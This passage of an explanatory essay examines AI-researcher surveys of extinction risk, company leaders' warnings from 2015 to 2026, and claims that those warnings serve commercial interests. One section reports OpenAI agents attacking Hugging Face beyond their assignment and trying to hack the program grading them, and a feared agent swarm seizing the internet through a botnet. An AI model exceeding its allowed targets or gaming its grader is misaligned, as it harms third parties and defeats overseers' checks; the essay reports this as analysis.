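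The respondents also had mixed views on the steps of the extinction argument. More than half called the alignment problem, the danger that an advanced system does what you asked for rather than what you wanted, very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of matching them. Grace and colleagues also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of these, taking action to gain power, was less likely than not.

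### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

Suppose nine researchers answer the extinction question with 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by nine, 16%. More than half of that mean comes from the one person who said 80%. If that person had said 20% instead, the mean would drop to about 9% and the median would stay at 5%.

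The real answers have a similar shape, with many small numbers and a long tail of large ones. One writer can therefore correctly report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% and another that they put it at 16%, though neither figure is a consensus. In the invented example, four of the nine people gave at least 10% and four gave 2% or less.

The mean is sensitive to a few extreme answers, but the median tends to stay at one round number and then jump to the next, because people like to answer in round numbers. If the fifth researcher in the example changed their answer from 5% to 10%, the median would double, while the mean would rise by about half a percentage point.

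### The 2024 survey

Something like this seems to have happened in the next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

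On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the version. The median is at least 10% whenever more than half of respondents give 10% or higher, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double it.

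Surveys since 2016 don't show a steady rise in concern. In the 2016 round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, six years before ChatGPT. In 2019 another team asked much the same question for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and got 2%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for that outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

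Researchers have changed their minds much more about timing. In 2016 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Grace and colleagues reported that this date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, and Portfolio reports 2042 for the latest round.

A higher estimate of the danger hasn't produced agreement about what to do. AI Impacts asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, but 72% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may well have changed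 in the two years between the surveys, but the figures don't measure by how much, because the newer question was about frontier development and the AI Impacts question was about global progress.

### What sceptical researchers have heard of

Field's small 2025 survey offers one explanation for why people with similar training give such different answers. Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and people in the other saw it as an agent that users may not be able to control.

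Field also asked respondents how familiar they were with some basic AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the step in the extinction argument about intermediate goals such as staying in operation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field concluded that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining them.

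Reading more might change some sceptics' minds, but the correlation could easily run the other way, since people who find an idea silly don't usually study it. People who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but their belief isn't evidence for it. Familiarity therefore doesn't show who is right. The result is more useful for interpreting an expert's dismissal, because a researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't have considered and rejected that step in the argument, at least under that name.

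### A panel on catastrophe by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the survey in three rounds in late 2025 as a Delphi study, a method for forecasting where there is little hard data. Each expert rates every risk anonymously, sees how the others reasoned, and may then revise the rating. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous.

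The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed that people took cost-effective precautions, they still rated five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

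These percentages cover much more than extinction, though they sound far more alarming than those from AI Impacts because 2030 is so close. An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage without threatening humanity's survival. An expert could therefore expect several such catastrophes by 2030 and still think human extinction practically impossible.

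IDM also mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That question covered only extinction, whereas the AI Impacts question included severe disempowerment and the Delphi panel's included large financial losses. Different people answered each question, but we would expect very different numbers from the definitions alone.

The panel included specialists in policy and governance, who may know more than computer scientists about how institutions cope with a new technology. But people who think the risks of AI are trivial rarely spend years working on them, so the panel probably underrepresents that view.

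### Why only 3% name extinction first

Portfolio also reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their main concern. This is almost certainly the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which *Nature*'s newsletter covered. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its own methods, says that survey was 53% larger than the 2023 round, or about 4,250 people.

This can be consistent with the finding that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something like it. O'Donovan's respondents answered an open question, while AI Impacts used a prompted one. The surveys also measured different things, since O'Donovan's asked what worried researchers most and AI Impacts asked how likely they thought extinction was. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance at some point in the future and still worry more about false information, which AI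 is already helping people to spread.

The AI Impacts respondents ranked their worries in a similar order. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for the manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Answers to an open question also tend to be spread across many concerns, so few people name any one of them. Even when the Delphi experts could each choose three concerns from a list of 24, only 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

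Still, 3% is very low, and it counts against the claim that extinction is AI researchers' main concern. It also gives some support to the distraction argument, since most researchers evidently think something else matters more at the moment. It doesn't show that the other 97% consider extinction impossible. AI Impacts criticizes the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for having a response rate of only 4% and for excluding about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a low response rate is a fair reason for caution about the exact percentage.

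### Who was invited and who replied

AI Impacts surveys people who publish at AI conferences, who are only some of the people with relevant knowledge. It acknowledges that staff of the leading developers are probably underrepresented, because their companies publish less and less at those conferences. These staff may also hold different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

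Some people who have worked at AI companies are much more worried than the median survey respondent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at roughly 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

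The choice of respondents can greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard University to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, asked before a public event on existential risk from AI. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject, so it was not a random sample of researchers or the public.

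Could the same thing have happened to AI Impacts, on a smaller scale? About 85% of the people it reached in 2023 didn't reply, and nor did about 90% in 2024. If worried researchers were keener to take part, the results would exaggerate the worry. AI Impacts has several answers:

- The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance when they came to extinction.
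- Only about 10% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs.
- Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was 5%, the same as for everyone.

These are good answers to the charge that a few committed campaigners produced the result. They don't rule out a milder bias, but we can estimate its effect. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. If researchers with that opinion had been twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34%, and if three times as likely, about 26%. Either correction would be large but would still leave a substantial minority of the field with that opinion.

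The last answer on the list shows that concern about AI did not drive those respondents to take part, but it also means that many of the estimates come from people who had barely considered the question. AI Impacts can reply that respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

Critics have also suspected AI Impacts of trying to please the survey's funders. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of the money on payments to respondents, which were meant to reduce bias. Grace and colleagues also registered their analysis plan in advance and published the full set of questions, which is better reassurance because outsiders can't check anyone's motives.

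### How much depends on the wording

The strongest evidence that these forecasts are unreliable comes from AI Impacts' own surveys. In 2023 it asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The first group's answers gave an even chance by 2047 and the second group's by 2116, although the two events sound almost the same. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains it.

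Probabilities of extinction may be just as fragile. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts points out that this is a single result, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Both points seem right, but nobody has shown that AI researchers would give similar answers if asked this way. Until someone does, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

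The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers more than extinction. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability respondents gave, because some of them described other disasters in their comments. News reports often drop the second half of the phrase, as in the Washington Examiner headline *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. In the same article, Grace says that the general belief that the risk isn't minuscule is more telling than the exact figure.

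Even forecasting specialists can misreport a survey result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

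### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but have no special skill at forecasting. Writing a good paper on machine learning also doesn't teach anyone how governments behave in an emergency, or how quickly a power company would notice an intruder. An estimate of extinction risk depends on both whether a very capable system is coming and whether people would manage to stop it, and an AI researcher's opinion should count for more on the first question than on the second.

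AI Impacts still defends surveying AI researchers. It thinks the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides how fast to develop AI. It also says the public has often heard that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That would be very reassuring if true, and a survey can test it even if none of the respondents are good at forecasting.

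## What company leaders have said about extinction, 2015 to 2026

AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers the same questions, so their answers are fairly easy to compare. Company leaders have mostly spoken in their own words, on stage, on social media or in essays. Two leaders who both say "20%" may be talking about different disasters, so the wording and date of each statement matter at least as much as the number.

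### Warnings from before OpenAI existed

Elon Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX when he began to warn the public about AI. In August 2014 he speculated in a tweet, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*, that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably our "biggest existential threat". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) left "probably" out of its headline. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quotes more of his answer, in which he leaned towards national or international oversight and said "we're summoning the demon". He compared AI's makers to the man in a horror story who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control the demon.

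Musk had no AI company of his own when he said this, but he had already invested in one called Vicarious, and *Worries Musk*, a web page hosted at Manchester University in Indiana, describes him as an early investor in DeepMind as well. The blog Astral Codex Ten is therefore not quite right that he said it before he had any business ventures in AI.

In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman was the head of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. In a blog post that month, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. A machine might wipe people out to get resources they were using, with no more ill will than we feel when we wash bacteria off our hands. He also expected self-preservation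 to help with many different goals, and thought progress might look slow for years and then "go vertical". The post included most of the steps in the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction.

In a second post, Altman called on the US and all other governments to regulate the development of such machines. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

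Altman made his best-known remark on the subject in June 2015, when he told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that he also said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety if he were President Obama. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) treats the remark about the end of the world as at least partly a joke. It probably was, but Altman makes much the same claim in his blog posts, at length and without joking.

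Amodei's record goes back further, though he was much less prominent then. Astral Codex Ten cites a 62-page debate on AI strategy from October 2013 in which he took part. In 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, he wondered on a podcast whether AI organisations would still cooperate once more of them saw how powerful the technology was. So none of the three invented the warning after he had an AI product to sell, though this doesn't show what any of them believes today.

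### What the percentages refer to

Amodei and Musk began to give probabilities for the danger in 2023. Amodei's figures below come from *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) and *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025). Musk's come from the Future of Life Institute's collection of statements.

| Speaker | Date | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" |
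| Musk | September 2023 | "above zero" | "AI will kill us all" |
| Musk | 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |

Of the four statements, only Musk's remark to US senators in September 2023 is clearly about everyone dying, and it hardly counts as an estimate. "Goes wrong" and "goes bad" could mean extinction, a dictatorship or something milder. None of the four includes a time frame.

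Other people then specify the outcome that a leader left vague. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives Musk's figure as a risk of up to 20% that AI "could destroy the world", which is probably his 2024 estimate in stronger words. In September 2025 an Axios interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave the 25% in the table for things going "really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, so either "really badly" includes moderately bad outcomes or he was speaking loosely. In either case, it would be a mistake to read the change since 2023 as a measured rise in his worry.

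Amodei and Musk usually paired their warnings with reassurance. Amodei told the 2023 audience not to "freak out about" existential risks, which were "not going to happen tomorrow". Hays (2024) reported that he saw no immediate danger from AI, though he objected to people who assumed that models would always be mere chatbots. In July 2025, after releasing a new model, Musk said AI would most likely turn out well. He had also more or less accepted that it might not, and said that if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

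### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

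Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes more of the thread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He wanted the labs to coordinate and thought preventing a race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

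Coxon's account is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of misconduct at Anthropic. He had been there for four months and, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that competitive pressure would make it do so later. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he still holds shares in OpenAI.

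Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with a junior researcher's resignation letter the day after it appeared. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

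Hubinger's estimate is much clearer than Amodei's or Musk's because he specified both an event, the death of all humans, and a period, ten years. It also differs from Coxon's claim more than "Jacob is correct" suggests, because Coxon's claim covered only the time to the end of the decade, about four years away. Hubinger did not say how much of his 10% fell before 2030.

By 9 September Coxon's post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That day Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee and issued his own warning. If people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". That outcome would fall short of extinction but would still be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

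### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

His other reason was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That much damage would meet the Delphi panel's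 $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe but fall far short of extinction. He expected the possible damage to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
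2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify that they are keeping to it.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He briefly considered a global pause, but TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thought an agreement on one "unlikely". He wanted the democracies to keep as large a lead over China as possible, since that lead would give them room to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports for keeping it, including restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of models.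 He also wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while lawmakers caught up. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Critics could fairly ask why Amodei didn't support the pause letter in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but the case for this kind of slowdown then depends on how much safety researchers can achieve in that time.

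### Who endorsed it, and what they endorsed

Altman and Musk both backed Amodei on the day the essay appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes both men. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to let in independent evaluators on the same terms. The next day he added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting.

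Musk's endorsement was "Dario is right". He then repeated that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). He had tweeted a similar claim twelve years earlier. Hassabis thought that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through, and he pointed to his own company's proposal for an industry standards body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported independent auditors, but warned that a handful of companies must not end up in control.

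It seems safer to read these endorsements as support for going slower than as evidence of what each leader thinks about extinction. Altman, Hassabis and Nadella supported a proposal about speed and inspection, which someone could support out of concern about cyberattacks alone. Of the four leaders, only Musk compared the danger to nuclear weapons in his endorsement.

### Leaders who disagree and companies that say little

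Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, has mostly criticised the people giving the warnings. The week before the essay, he said that AI labs were emphasising security problems because they planned to sell security products: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" He had earlier accused Amodei of thinking only he could build AI safely and of wanting to control the whole industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie", as Fortune (2025) reported, and described himself as the real optimist about AI. Huang's remarks about motives don't address whether people could control a superintelligence.

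In a 2024 podcast interview, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on risks it could see today. But he took bioweapons seriously, and said he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having very powerful AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was much more dismissive. He called talk of existential risk "complete B.S." and asked for "a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about superintelligence. He now heads an AI company, AMI Labs, and still rejects the extinction warning.

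The Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies and their leaders said about extreme risks up to mid-2025:

| Company | The company itself | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly | Regularly |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely | Regularly, in interviews |
| xAI | Does not | Musk has since 2014 |
| Meta | Rarely | Rarely, and mostly to play them down |
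| Zhipu AI | Does not | Chief executive signed a joint warning |
| DeepSeek | Does not | Do not |

The institute organised the pause letter and is hardly neutral, but it gives a source for nearly every quotation, so readers can check its judgments. At least one judgment looks too harsh. The institute reports that Google's leadership, as distinct from Google DeepMind's, does not discuss extreme risks, and it quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". But on Lex Fridman's podcast the same year, Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic, because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew.

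DeepSeek's founder rarely speaks in public, but his silence doesn't show that he thinks AI is safe. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. The head of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, has signed a statement that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", although his company's communications don't mention these risks.

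Altman has changed his tone more than any of the others. In 2023 he wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential, and he urged the US Senate to require licenses for AI developers. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) covers his much more optimistic blog post about the coming "Intelligence Age". In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A month later, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Superintelligence Predictions Include ‘Whole Classes of Jobs’* (Jackson, 2025) reported that he thought superintelligence was close and would transform the 2030s. In September 2026 he agreed to pace frontier AI development. He may have become less worried and then more worried again, or he may have tailored his statements to his audiences, and the statements alone can't show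 which.

### Five types of statement

Most of what leaders say on this subject falls into one of five types:

- A warning says that something terrible could happen. Hassabis has said that AI "could also be terribly destructive".
- A reassurance says that it probably won't, as when Musk said in 2025, "Most likely it'll be good."
- A promise of benefits describes what AI will do for people. Amodei thinks it "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years".
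- A call for regulation asks governments to act. "We welcome a federal framework," Altman wrote in September 2026.
- A conditional promise says what the company would do in some future situation. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this from his follow-up essay of November 2026.

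The five types of statement differ in how easily others can hold the speaker to them. A warning commits the speaker to nothing, and a promise of benefits can't be checked for years. The conditional promise depends on a change in what Amodei and his colleagues believe, which outsiders can't observe, even though it sounds like the strongest commitment. His unconditional promise to admit outside evaluators is much easier to check.

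A single text often contains several types of statement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* opens with cures and a renaissance of democracy, then describes the swarm and the botnet, commits Anthropic to evaluators, asks governments for help, and reassures readers that progress "will still seem fast". Amodei (2026) had combined these types in much the same way that January in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it, but he also wrote that he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail" and told readers to "avoid doomerism". A reporter could accurately quote that essay as a warning or as a rebuke to people who give warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) led with its warning about the "real danger" of damage to civilisation.

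Amodei's mixture of optimism and warning annoys people who are more worried than he is. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took the message to be that AI might kill everyone but that readers should be careful not to take this too seriously or say it too plainly. After the November essay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei seems to feel obliged to begin with AI's great potential, which he asserts more than he argues for. This complaint about emphasis is reasonable, but the mixture by itself is poor evidence of insincerity, because someone who really expects a 75% chance of a wonderful future and a 25% chance of a terrible one would have to talk about both.

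### The same risk in formal language

Leaders and staff choose milder words when many people have to agree on them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the source of Amodei's phrase. The statement describes a real risk that AI progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that progress, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

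In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts not spelling out the existential threat as one of the letter's clever moves, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. For the same reason, the 1,171 signatures can't all be counted as agreement with Hubinger. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. One signatory, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, had also signed the CAIS statement on "the risk of extinction" in 2023. The milder language of 2026 therefore doesn't mean that he or anyone else had become less worried.

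Developers use even drier language when they report on their own models. According to Nairametrics, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out that its forthcoming Astra model would reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tracks. Such a disclosure concerns what one model can do in tests and doesn't require an estimate of whether humanity will survive. It is much less quotable than "AI could kill all humans", but others can check it by testing the same model, which they can't do with Hubinger's 10%.

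## Do the warnings serve the companies' interests?

Altman, Amodei and Musk all warned about AI before they had an AI product to sell, but a warning can be sincere at first and become useful later. Many people suspect this has happened. The investor Michael Burry calls the recent warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. After Anthropic and OpenAI again asked for limits on their industry, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2 December 2026) suggested the companies might just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

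Hyping a product and blocking competitors are separate accusations. Other critics add that the companies want an excuse for a slowdown they can't avoid. Each theory predicts something different:

| Suspected purpose of the warnings | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| To advertise how powerful the product is | Customers and investors respond well, and companies stress the danger when they have something to sell |
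| To win rules that shut out rivals (regulatory capture) | Companies lobby for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves, and against rules that bind only themselves |
| To excuse a slowdown that a lack of money or data centres would force anyway | Warnings get louder when money or data centres run short, and the companies nearest their limits are the keenest to slow down |

### Fear as advertising

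One theory is that the warnings help sell AI, because AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business. Scott Alexander describes this theory on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but rejects it along with other theories that the warnings serve the companies' interests. The political scientist Ian Bremmer made a similar argument about investors, writing for GZERO Media in September 2026. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending huge amounts of cash, much of it borrowed, and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was good business to build excitement about their models. Bremmer thinks the risks are real but that AI leaders exaggerate them, in some cases strategically and in others subconsciously.

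Altman has made a similar charge against Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to release generally, and gave access to only 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it, and then sells shelters for $100 million to customers of their own choosing. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate. Soon afterwards, as Fast Company pointed out, OpenAI released its own security tool with restricted access, so Altman can hardly treat restricted access as proof of a marketing trick.

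The comparison with bomb shelters makes some sense for hacking, because a model that finds security flaws can also help customers fix them, but much less for extinction, because nobody sells protection against it. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger (Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*) thinks Altman is telling investors not to miss out when he makes frightening predictions, but his example is a prediction that AI will eliminate huge amounts of human work. Investors may well take that as a promise of profit. It is less obvious why a warning of extinction would make them pay more for a company's shares.

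If the warnings are meant as advertising, they seem to be working badly. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reported in April that Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric after personal attacks on some of them. In August, Altman complained that the industry had dwelt on extinction and job losses and failed to explain AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. Kinzinger himself blames years of frightening talk for much of the public opposition to data centres, which the companies badly need.

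The warnings didn't clearly please investors either. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that anxiety about AI contributed to a fall in stock markets after Amodei's September essay. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. The warnings could also be advertising that backfired, but companies usually drop campaigns that backfire, and these leaders have returned to the subject for years. The advertising theory is more plausible for the launch of a particular product, such as Mythos, than for the extinction warnings in general.

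### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulation can help a large company because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company may favor the law if the start-up can't afford to comply.

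On 14 September 2026, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* notes that he didn't name any company or explain what the companies hoped to gain.

Other critics have suggested specific motives. Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argues that the target is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, study and alter. A law requiring someone to control how people use a model would be very hard to apply to one already on thousands of computers. Dossier, a publication hostile to the AI safety movement, calls Amodei's plan a bid for a cartel, in which compliance costs would shut smaller competitors out of the market.

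Vance made a different complaint on the *All-In* podcast. He said the companies claim to have built Frankenstein and then ask for world government to deal with it, while denying other businesses the tools to defend themselves. His advice was "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". His argument is about sincerity, since someone who believed the warning would supposedly stop. He overlooks the reason Coxon reported from inside the labs, where researchers expect a competitor to carry on without them. They can sincerely believe this, even if it may be a poor excuse for continuing.

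President Donald Trump, posting on the same day as Vance's first remarks, expected regulation to hurt the companies. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. If he is right about the effect, the regulatory capture theory is wrong, because the rules would bankrupt the companies instead of helping them dominate the market.

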